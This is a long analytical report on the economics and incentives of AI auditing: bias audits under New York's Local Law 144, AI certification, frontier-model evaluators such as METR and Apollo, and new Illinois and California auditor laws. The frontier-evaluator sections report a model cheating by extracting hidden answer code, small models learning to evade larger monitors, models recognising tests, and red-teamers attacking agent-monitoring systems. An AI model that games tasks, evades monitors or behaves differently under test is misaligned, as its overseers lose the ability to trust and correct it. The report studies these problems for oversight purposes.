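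Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and has obtained the certificate, says the process includes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG's American firm also has one, for a product that analyses how organisations work, and KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make the product invent facts or obey malicious instructions hidden in its input. These numbers come from companies advertising their certificates, and a large number of tests does not show that they were difficult.

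The retesting is the more useful addition. AIUC-1 requires new tests at least every quarter, whereas companies usually renew a SOC 2 report once a year. If an update makes an agent unsafe at a random moment, the fault would go undetected for an average of six months with annual tests and six weeks with quarterly tests, assuming the tests can detect it. Automation makes quarterly testing affordable, so buyers would receive part of the saving as extra testing rather than as a lower fee.

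A second tester could check these results by repeating the scenarios, but the SOC 2 half of the offering still depends on the auditor's judgement and on peer review.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering promising but warns that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she would benefit if buyers agreed.

As an insurer, AIUC has a reason to want strict tests. That reason is weaker if a company buys the certificate without the insurance, because AIUC would then presumably earn money from the certificate while someone else bore the loss.

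## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Companies usually buy SOC 2 reports because their customers ask for them, but the law requires some employers in New York City to buy a bias audit. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023 and made New York the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The required test is so simple that a computer can do nearly all of the calculation, and until recently the city hardly checked whether employers had paid for an audit.

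### What employers have to buy

The law applies to tools that produce a score, ranking or similar output and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a tool if an employer gives its score 50% of the weight in a decision and an interview 30%, but probably doesn't cover the same tool if another employer gives the score 30% and the interview 40%.

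An employer that uses a covered tool needs an audit from the past year. It has to post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Asian women, but leaves out age and disability. The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Under Local Law 144, the auditor cannot have a financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of them from firms that sold audits or related services under the law. The interviewees disagreed about what independence required. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on reducing bias, while others thought that advice would disqualify it. Some employers had another department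 do the audit and considered that independent. Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from most consulting for the public companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no comparable list of banned services.

### A calculation that fits in a spreadsheet

Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for jobs through a tool that decides who gets an interview:

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
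|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.75 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so for women it is 30/40, or 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, which is known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish any ratio and keep using the tool, although using it may break other laws.

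An audit needs at most 23 ratios for each tool and position: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software from its authors' audit firm, Eticas, that does the required test "at a fraction of the cost of manual auditing services". Holistic AI, another auditor, sells a platform that calculates the same figures.

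For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large disparities among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the median test cannot reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, one of the main sellers of these audits, which has to use the test despite its researchers' objections.

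Getting reliable data is much harder than calculating the ratios. Many employers do not record applicants' race or sex, and the vendors that hold the data are often reluctant to release it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that its only adversary had been the vendor. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which the city's rules prohibit.

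Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that the data can come from any place and period. One of the auditors interviewed said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Checking where the data came from takes skilled staff, and the published table looks the same whether or not anyone did it. An auditor who has to cut costs is therefore more likely to skip this work than the arithmetic.

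### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough review of the results, found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 identified auditors, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI produced over half of the reports.

Many of the audits were poor even by the law's modest standard. Auditors may use invented test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Such an audit cannot show how the tool treats real applicants. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one above 1 because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

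Missing data was a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.875. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could test this way could be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

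They also found employers whose audits of what seemed to be the same tool contained identical results. In security compliance, identical reports are a warning sign of an audit mill, but here they may be legitimate because the law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data. With pooled data, however, an applicant often cannot tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it.

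### Why so few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software does not "substantially assist" its decisions, or might have posted the audit where the students did not look. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count employers that comply but not those that don't. The law can also change behaviour without producing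 an audit. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy paper based on the same interviews, a person with experience at a software vendor explained that everybody was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8 because it was "basically grounds for a lawsuit". Wright and colleagues found one employer that had posted an audit with two low ratios and later removed it.

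In DeAngelo's terms, the auditor may both find the problem and report it to the client without the public ever hearing about it. Suppose 100 employers pay for honest audits and 40 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish their audits but only 10 of these 40 do, applicants will see 70 audits, of which 14% show a problem, compared with 40% of all 100 audits.

The published results are consistent with employers withholding bad results but do not prove that they did. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every bad result.

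### A regulator that found one problem

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but applicants seldom know enough to make one. They would have to know that an employer used a tool, that it gave the tool enough weight for the law to apply, and that no audit existed. Some clients told their auditors they would wait to see whether the city fined anyone. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action as of their 2025 paper.

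In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the DCWP had found one. The breaches are unproven, but both sets of officials applied the same definitions, so the law's vague wording alone cannot explain such a large gap.

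The DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has also become generally more aggressive. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff than his predecessors, as WilmerHale warned clients in November in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). More staff would help the DCWP find missing audits, but they would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives its software.

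### Why a better audit is hard to sell

None of these studies collected prices, so we can't tell from them whether fees for bias audits have fallen. They do show why an employer would have little reason to pay more than the minimum.

A single violation that lasts all year can cost an employer up to $547,500 in fines. If the chance of paying that is one in 1,000, the expected fine is about $550, and an employer that cares only about fines would not pay more than that for an audit. If better enforcement raised the chance to one in 20, the same employer would pay up to about $27,000. But it would still buy the cheapest audit the law accepts, because a $5,000 audit prevents the fine just as well as a $25,000 one.

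Stricter enforcement would therefore improve the audits only if the DCWP also checked how auditors did the work. Some employers may even value a careful audit less than a careless one, since a careful audit is more likely to produce a ratio that a lawyer can use against them.

Auditors who cannot charge more for audits can sell other services alongside them. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that advising clients on responsible AI was more lucrative than auditing, which may be one-off or annual work. Both worked for firms that prepare clients for audits, so they had reason to favour advice. But other firms sold both audits and advice, which gives them the same incentive American accounting firms had before 2002 to charge little for audits and keep clients happy.

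A bias audit should arguably be cheap. The law requires only a comparison of the rates at which a tool lets different groups through. Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, so an employer gains nothing by paying one of them five times as much. Some of the auditors interviewed praised the test for being straightforward. A standard formula also lets people compare employers, and a low price makes the requirement easier for small employers to bear.

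Employers can buy audits that go beyond the ratios New York's law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for that law that also reviews the employer's governance and assesses risks. Software may make deeper tests cheap too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that examines individual decisions as well as group averages, and runs each stage with a single command. It recommends that a person review every decision the software flags, so some of the cost would remain. One auditor said the basic audit had led clients to think more seriously about responsible AI, which suggests that a cheap test can create demand for better ones.

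This case for cheap audits is convincing on the arithmetic but less so on the data. An employer that volunteers for a deeper audit is probably already worried about bias, while one that wants only the certificate can give a cheap auditor flattering data. The 2008 fee cuts may have led auditors to do less than the standards required. New York's standard requires very little of auditors, so an audit there can be superficial even without pressure from low fees.

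Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small percentage of audited systems, running each one with its developers and auditors to check that the data was genuine. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The calculation would stay cheap, and auditors would have a reason to spend time on the data if a bad result had consequences for them. Local Law 144 fines employers but sets no penalty for careless auditors.

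## Independent evaluators of frontier AI models

Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models have far fewer evaluators to choose from than New York employers, who can buy their bias audits from the cheapest firm. METR, probably the best known of these evaluators, charges nothing, so fee pressure has little effect on it. But developers also have power over evaluators because they decide who may test a model before release, how deeply, and often what the testers may publish.

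### Who funds the evaluators

Donations pay for nearly all of the work at METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. A small contract with the European AI Office, which oversees advanced models for the EU, pays for the rest. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It takes no payment for its evaluations or for reviewing developers' own risk reports, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

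Elizabeth Barnes of METR has conceded that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave its free access to models as an example. At the time, METR also accepted some donations from individual employees of AI companies, but it has since stopped doing so.

If a developer withdrew free use of its public models, donors could probably cover the cost. Epoch AI, another non-profit evaluator, received $600,000 for computing from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support in October, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. But donors cannot buy early access to a model that its developer does not want to share.

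Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), thinks developers should pay for evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for fair market value, as evaluators in established industries would. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.

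In January 2026 Apollo Research left the charity that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, which commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. It raised money from investors to build a separate business selling tools that monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Its first target customers are leading companies that build or use such agents, which may include developers whose models it evaluates. A developer could then reward a mild evaluation with a large software order, much as Enron could reward Arthur Andersen with consulting work. Apollo has tried to limit this risk by reserving board seats for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders.

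The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, so neither developers nor donors control its income. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute has built one of the world's largest teams for this work. AISI also helps to fund METR.

Free evaluations may make it harder for other evaluators to charge. A developer that can get a respected evaluation free from METR has less reason to pay Apollo, although the two specialise in different dangers. METR's price is low because donors have covered its costs, so its evaluations need not be less thorough. But the number of evaluations then depends on what donors will fund rather than on how many models need testing.

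### What evaluators see and what they may publish

METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies when it first worked with developers, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* gives METR's view that these were informal pilots and that nobody should consider the models to have been "audited".

The terms were better three years later, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR could use the final model and a second version that it calls "railfree", and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and shared reports of incidents inside the company.

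In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

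According to Sato, a METR employee, the cuts made to an earlier evaluation after a similar review included details of a checklist that OpenAI had filled in, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. These cuts sound harmless, and Sato says they did not affect the conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see the missing text.

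METR also reviews risk reports that developers write about themselves. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks people too often confuse such reviews with testing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he distinguishes generating facts, such as measuring what a model can do, from analysing evidence that the company has mostly produced itself. The two need different skills. A reviewer may spot a bad argument and still miss a false number that the company supplied.

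In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, using an unredacted version that Anthropic gave it. METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that much of the case rested on evidence the public could not see, including a survey of Anthropic's staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each conclusion that depends on such evidence, but it does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

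Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can conclude from an audit:

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
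| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider check of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels could make less thorough assessments easier to notice. If two evaluators both offer an "independent assessment" and one charges half as much, a buyer could ask whether the cheaper one is selling AAL-1 and the other AAL-2. Someone would still have to check that the work matched the label. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, which would gain work if developers followed the advice.

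Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is no longer enough. In the summaries on *Our blog*, it cites a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

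Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar offer in September 2026. Evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff almost become their friends, which makes criticism difficult. But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are useless without it. It is hard to see how evaluators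 could get that access without getting to know the staff.

### A common standard for evaluators

If each evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can choose the one that accepts the worst terms, which is one reason for evaluators to agree on terms in advance. Several of them formed a network, the AI Evaluator Forum, which launched at an event in San Diego hosted by the non-profit laboratory Transluce. Transluce's announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. METR contributed to that standard, AEF-1, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes it as covering the independence, access and transparency that third-party evaluations need.

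Combining the three makes sense because an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer can still depend on it for access. Evaluators can hold one another to the standard but cannot make a developer accept it. Their bargaining power comes from how few organisations can test for a certain danger. If those few all refuse to work below AEF-1, the developer has to accept its terms, do without an outside test or wait for a less demanding evaluator to appear. American accountants once used a common rule to limit price competition, and the courts struck it down. A rule about access and publication is easier to defend because it protects the people who rely on the report.

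AISI and its counterparts in other countries have completed their first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators. In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to advise on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

### How access can act like a quasi-rent

An evaluator of frontier models depends on access to them for its research, reputation and fundraising, so access to the next model can play the same role as the yearly surplus from a client in DeAngelo's model.

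Suppose an evaluator works with five developers, values each relationship equally, and discovers something damaging about one of them. If it publishes the finding, it will lose that developer. If it hides the finding and someone exposes this, all five relationships will become worthless because nobody will believe its reports. Hiding the finding is therefore in its interest if the chance of exposure is below 20%. For an auditor with a hundred clients, the chance would have to be below 1%. Because there are so few frontier developers, the fear of losing other clients does less to keep an evaluator honest.

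Donors can partly offset this. If they would also leave a dishonest evaluator, and their support is worth as much to it as all five relationships together, the threshold falls to 10%. It falls further if developers do not always punish criticism. If there is only a 30% chance that a developer cuts off a critic, hiding the finding benefits the evaluator only when the chance of exposure is below 3%.

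Some evidence suggests that developers tolerate criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to how Anthropic framed its questions, among other things. Anthropic nevertheless let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in October and November.

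This was a fairly mild test. METR had found fault with an argument, and there is no sign that its criticism delayed a product or cost Anthropic much money. A developer might respond differently to a finding that forced it to postpone its most profitable model. Outsiders also can't see the criticisms that evaluators decided not to make.

Limited access can also reduce the chance of finding a problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers may choose these well, but they control the choice. An evaluator that receives only the final model, a week before release, can report everything it finds and still miss a great deal. A fee cut that halved its hours would have much the same effect.

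The comparison with a quasi-rent is imperfect. Accounting firms can compete for a client's future fees by losing money in the first year. Evaluators that charge nothing have no fee to cut, though they could compete by accepting a stricter non-disclosure agreement or a shorter test. A listed company must replace an auditor it dismisses, while a developer can often do without an evaluator unless the law requires one. A listed American company must also announce that its auditor has left, but a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back may have nothing to announce.

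Evaluators can work without permission once a model is public. Three of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists involved no cooperation from the developer. All three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Shlegeris says losing official relationships with developers would be a disappointment for Redwood but "by no means an existential threat". Organisations like his can be blunter, though they may know less about what happens inside a developer.

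Evaluators could also mark developers down for refusing access, but Shlegeris points out that this can make their ratings less credible. The website AI Lab Watch once gave Google a low rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously. If evaluators guess generously instead, a developer with something to hide gains by keeping quiet.

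Giving access also takes engineering work from developers, even when the evaluator charges nothing. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support on our end". In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone with apparent inside knowledge explained that engineers had to keep a model running for METR while they were rebuilding the systems around it. Access also risks leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which uses codenames for unreleased models. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer under pressure to save money might cut its engineering support for evaluators long before anyone argued about a fee.

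### Which parts of an evaluation have become cheaper

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. This kind of evaluation involves writing tasks, timing people, running the model, grading its answers, reading its transcripts (the records of what it did) and deciding what the results mean. Automation has affected the cost of each step quite differently.

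Running the model is already mostly automated. AISI publishes a free evaluation framework, Inspect, which Apollo adopted in 2024, so evaluators do not each have to build their own. But longer tasks use more computing, and agents can use a lot of it on a single attempt. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for computing, which gives a rough idea of what a non-profit may need, although it was not the price of one evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum says that fully repeating a developer's tests also takes significant time and computing.

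Grading costs very little when a program can check the answer, but the grade can overstate the quality of the work. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of software projects to review code by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, according to METR's *Notes*. If an agent passes 70% of such tests, perhaps 35% of its work would be good enough to use. An evaluator could publish the 70% at almost no cost, but finding out how much of the work was usable took people who knew the software.

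Automation has probably saved the most labour in reading transcripts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August explains how an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. The system also helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be hiding its abilities. Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 transcripts, the model cheats in 50, and a person needs 15 minutes to read each transcript. Reading them all would take 250 hours. If an AI reader caught 90% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest transcripts, a person would have only 64 to check, which would take 16 hours, but would never see five of the cases of cheating.

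Those error rates are invented, and real ones vary with the models involved. METR has tested AI monitors on agents that were secretly working on a second task, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for February shows that accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was compared with the agent. In another experiment, METR found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a reader's accuracy once and rely on that figure for every later model.

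Even perfect detection would leave a decision about what to do with the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. It sometimes extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
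|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It used different benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of others. A program could have produced any row of the table for the same price, and a customer who wanted a single number might not have learned about the others.

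Writing tasks and timing people on them have become more expensive because evaluators need harder tasks as models improve. By February 2026, models were close to solving nearly everything in METR's expanded task set. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that longer tasks cost increasingly more to build and check. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

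If an evaluator pays three experts $100 an hour each to attempt every task, timing a one-hour task costs $300 and timing a 27-hour task costs $8,100. Timing fifty 27-hour tasks would cost $405,000 before the evaluator runs any models.

In November 2026 METR reported that the abilities that matter most for AI research were improving fast and "getting harder to measure". Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. After a year at that rate, tasks would have to be about ten times as long to be equally demanding, and timing people on them would cost about ten times as much. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, and human performance is a poor benchmark for models that exceed it. METR may have to rely more on estimates or use a different measure.

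Models also increasingly recognise tests. METR's *Notes* describes an experiment from November in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because a setting looked fake. Transluce found in August that models were somewhat more cautious when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average. Automation makes it cheap to run a test 10,000 times instead of 100, but the extra runs will not correct the result if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

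Experienced people still have to make the final judgement. METR and Redwood each sent one person to spend three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses. One METR employee had already spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic. Developers also want to hire the few hundred people who specialise in this work. On its *Careers* page, METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies.

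A hypothetical budget shows how these changes combine. An evaluation costs 100: 40 for writing tasks and timing people, 15 for running the model, 25 for grading and reading, and 20 for judgement. Automation cuts grading and reading to 5, but the cost of tasks and human timings doubles to 80. The evaluation now costs 120, while a client who had read only about the new grading software would expect to pay 80.

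### Wider testing or a cheap score

Evaluators could use what they save through automation to test more often and more widely. Brundage and colleagues want automated checks of fast-changing things, such as how a model responds to users, alongside occasional deep reviews of slow-changing ones, such as a company's safety culture. An audit's findings would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held. This would improve on a report that may be out of date within weeks.

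The non-profits will probably put any savings from automation into more work, because they have no client fees to reduce and plenty left to do. *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who describes independent evaluators as "woefully under-resourced" and unable to keep up with requests from companies and governments. METR's record suggests that extra effort has gone into depth more than breadth. It lists nine reports on models from 2025 and two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but in 2026 it also published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, attacked two developers' monitoring systems and investigated the Hugging Face incident. The number of reports is a crude measure, since METR also publishes time horizons separately, but METR does not appear to be replacing its judgement with automated scores.

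The danger is greater among evaluators that charge fees. A developer that only needs a document for a customer or a regulator may accept a benchmark score, which a newcomer could produce with free software and no inside access. Apollo's published norms already mention the need to prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations.

So far, the scarcity of qualified evaluators and the willingness of donors to pay for work that developers get free have limited that race. Both could change if regulation creates many new paying customers. Strict qualification requirements from the AI Office may then leave too few evaluators for everyone who needs one, while lax requirements could let a developer meet its obligation with an automated test that its model recognises.

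## The Illinois and California laws on AI auditors

Evaluators of frontier models have so far had few paying customers, but state laws may soon bring them more. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, and California passed two laws about the auditors. Neither state sets a minimum fee or number of hours, so developers will be free to bargain over the price, as KPMG did.

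### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The audit rule in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths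 or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

From the same date, or 90 days after it first meets the definition if that is later, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish the framework, report on new models and avoid misleading statements about risk. Under the enacted text, the auditor doesn't have to check duties in other sections, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

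The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so a firm without such staff may qualify by using contractors. The auditor also has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but accountants developed those standards for company accounts, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications and the contents of the audit after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. Anthropic, which is likely to be audited under the law, thus had some say in the rules for its auditors, though that does not prove that the changes weakened the rules.

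The developer has to give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read this material at the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but could also leave the auditor with few records, so anyone checking the audit a year later might find little of the evidence behind its conclusion.

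The auditor's report has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It also has to name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information they reviewed. These disclosures should expose some superficial audits. If one report names 12 people who read internal test results and another names two who read the public framework, readers can see that the audits differed, but they won't learn the fees or the hours worked.

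Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Employers under New York City's Local Law 144 could buy an audit and keep a bad result to themselves. An Illinois developer would find that harder. From 2027 it has to file a yearly disclosure statement with the agency, so officials will know whose report is missing. However, the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer could hire an auditor on time and then argue over drafts for months.

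Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it fails to have the audit or to follow its own framework. If an honest auditor describes four deviations from that framework and the attorney general treats each as a separate violation, the developer could owe up to $10 million. If a lenient auditor calls the same conduct substantial compliance, the developer may owe nothing. Developers therefore have a financial reason to choose a lenient auditor, even though the Act forbids them to link an auditor's pay to its findings. The Act contains no penalty for the auditor.

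### California's registry and verification organisations

California's two laws date from 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets rules for AI auditors in general, and SB 813 creates an optional higher status for some of them. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

The final text of California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test that only measures what a model can do would probably fall outside the rule.

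To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. Registration requires no examination or minimum experience. The agency must publish a warning that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements. An audit mill could register, and some buyers would probably take its number as a sign of quality.

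The rules on conduct are more demanding:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not by itself count.
- It may not audit a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over.
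- An auditor may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.
- It has to keep the evidence behind its results for at least 10 years.

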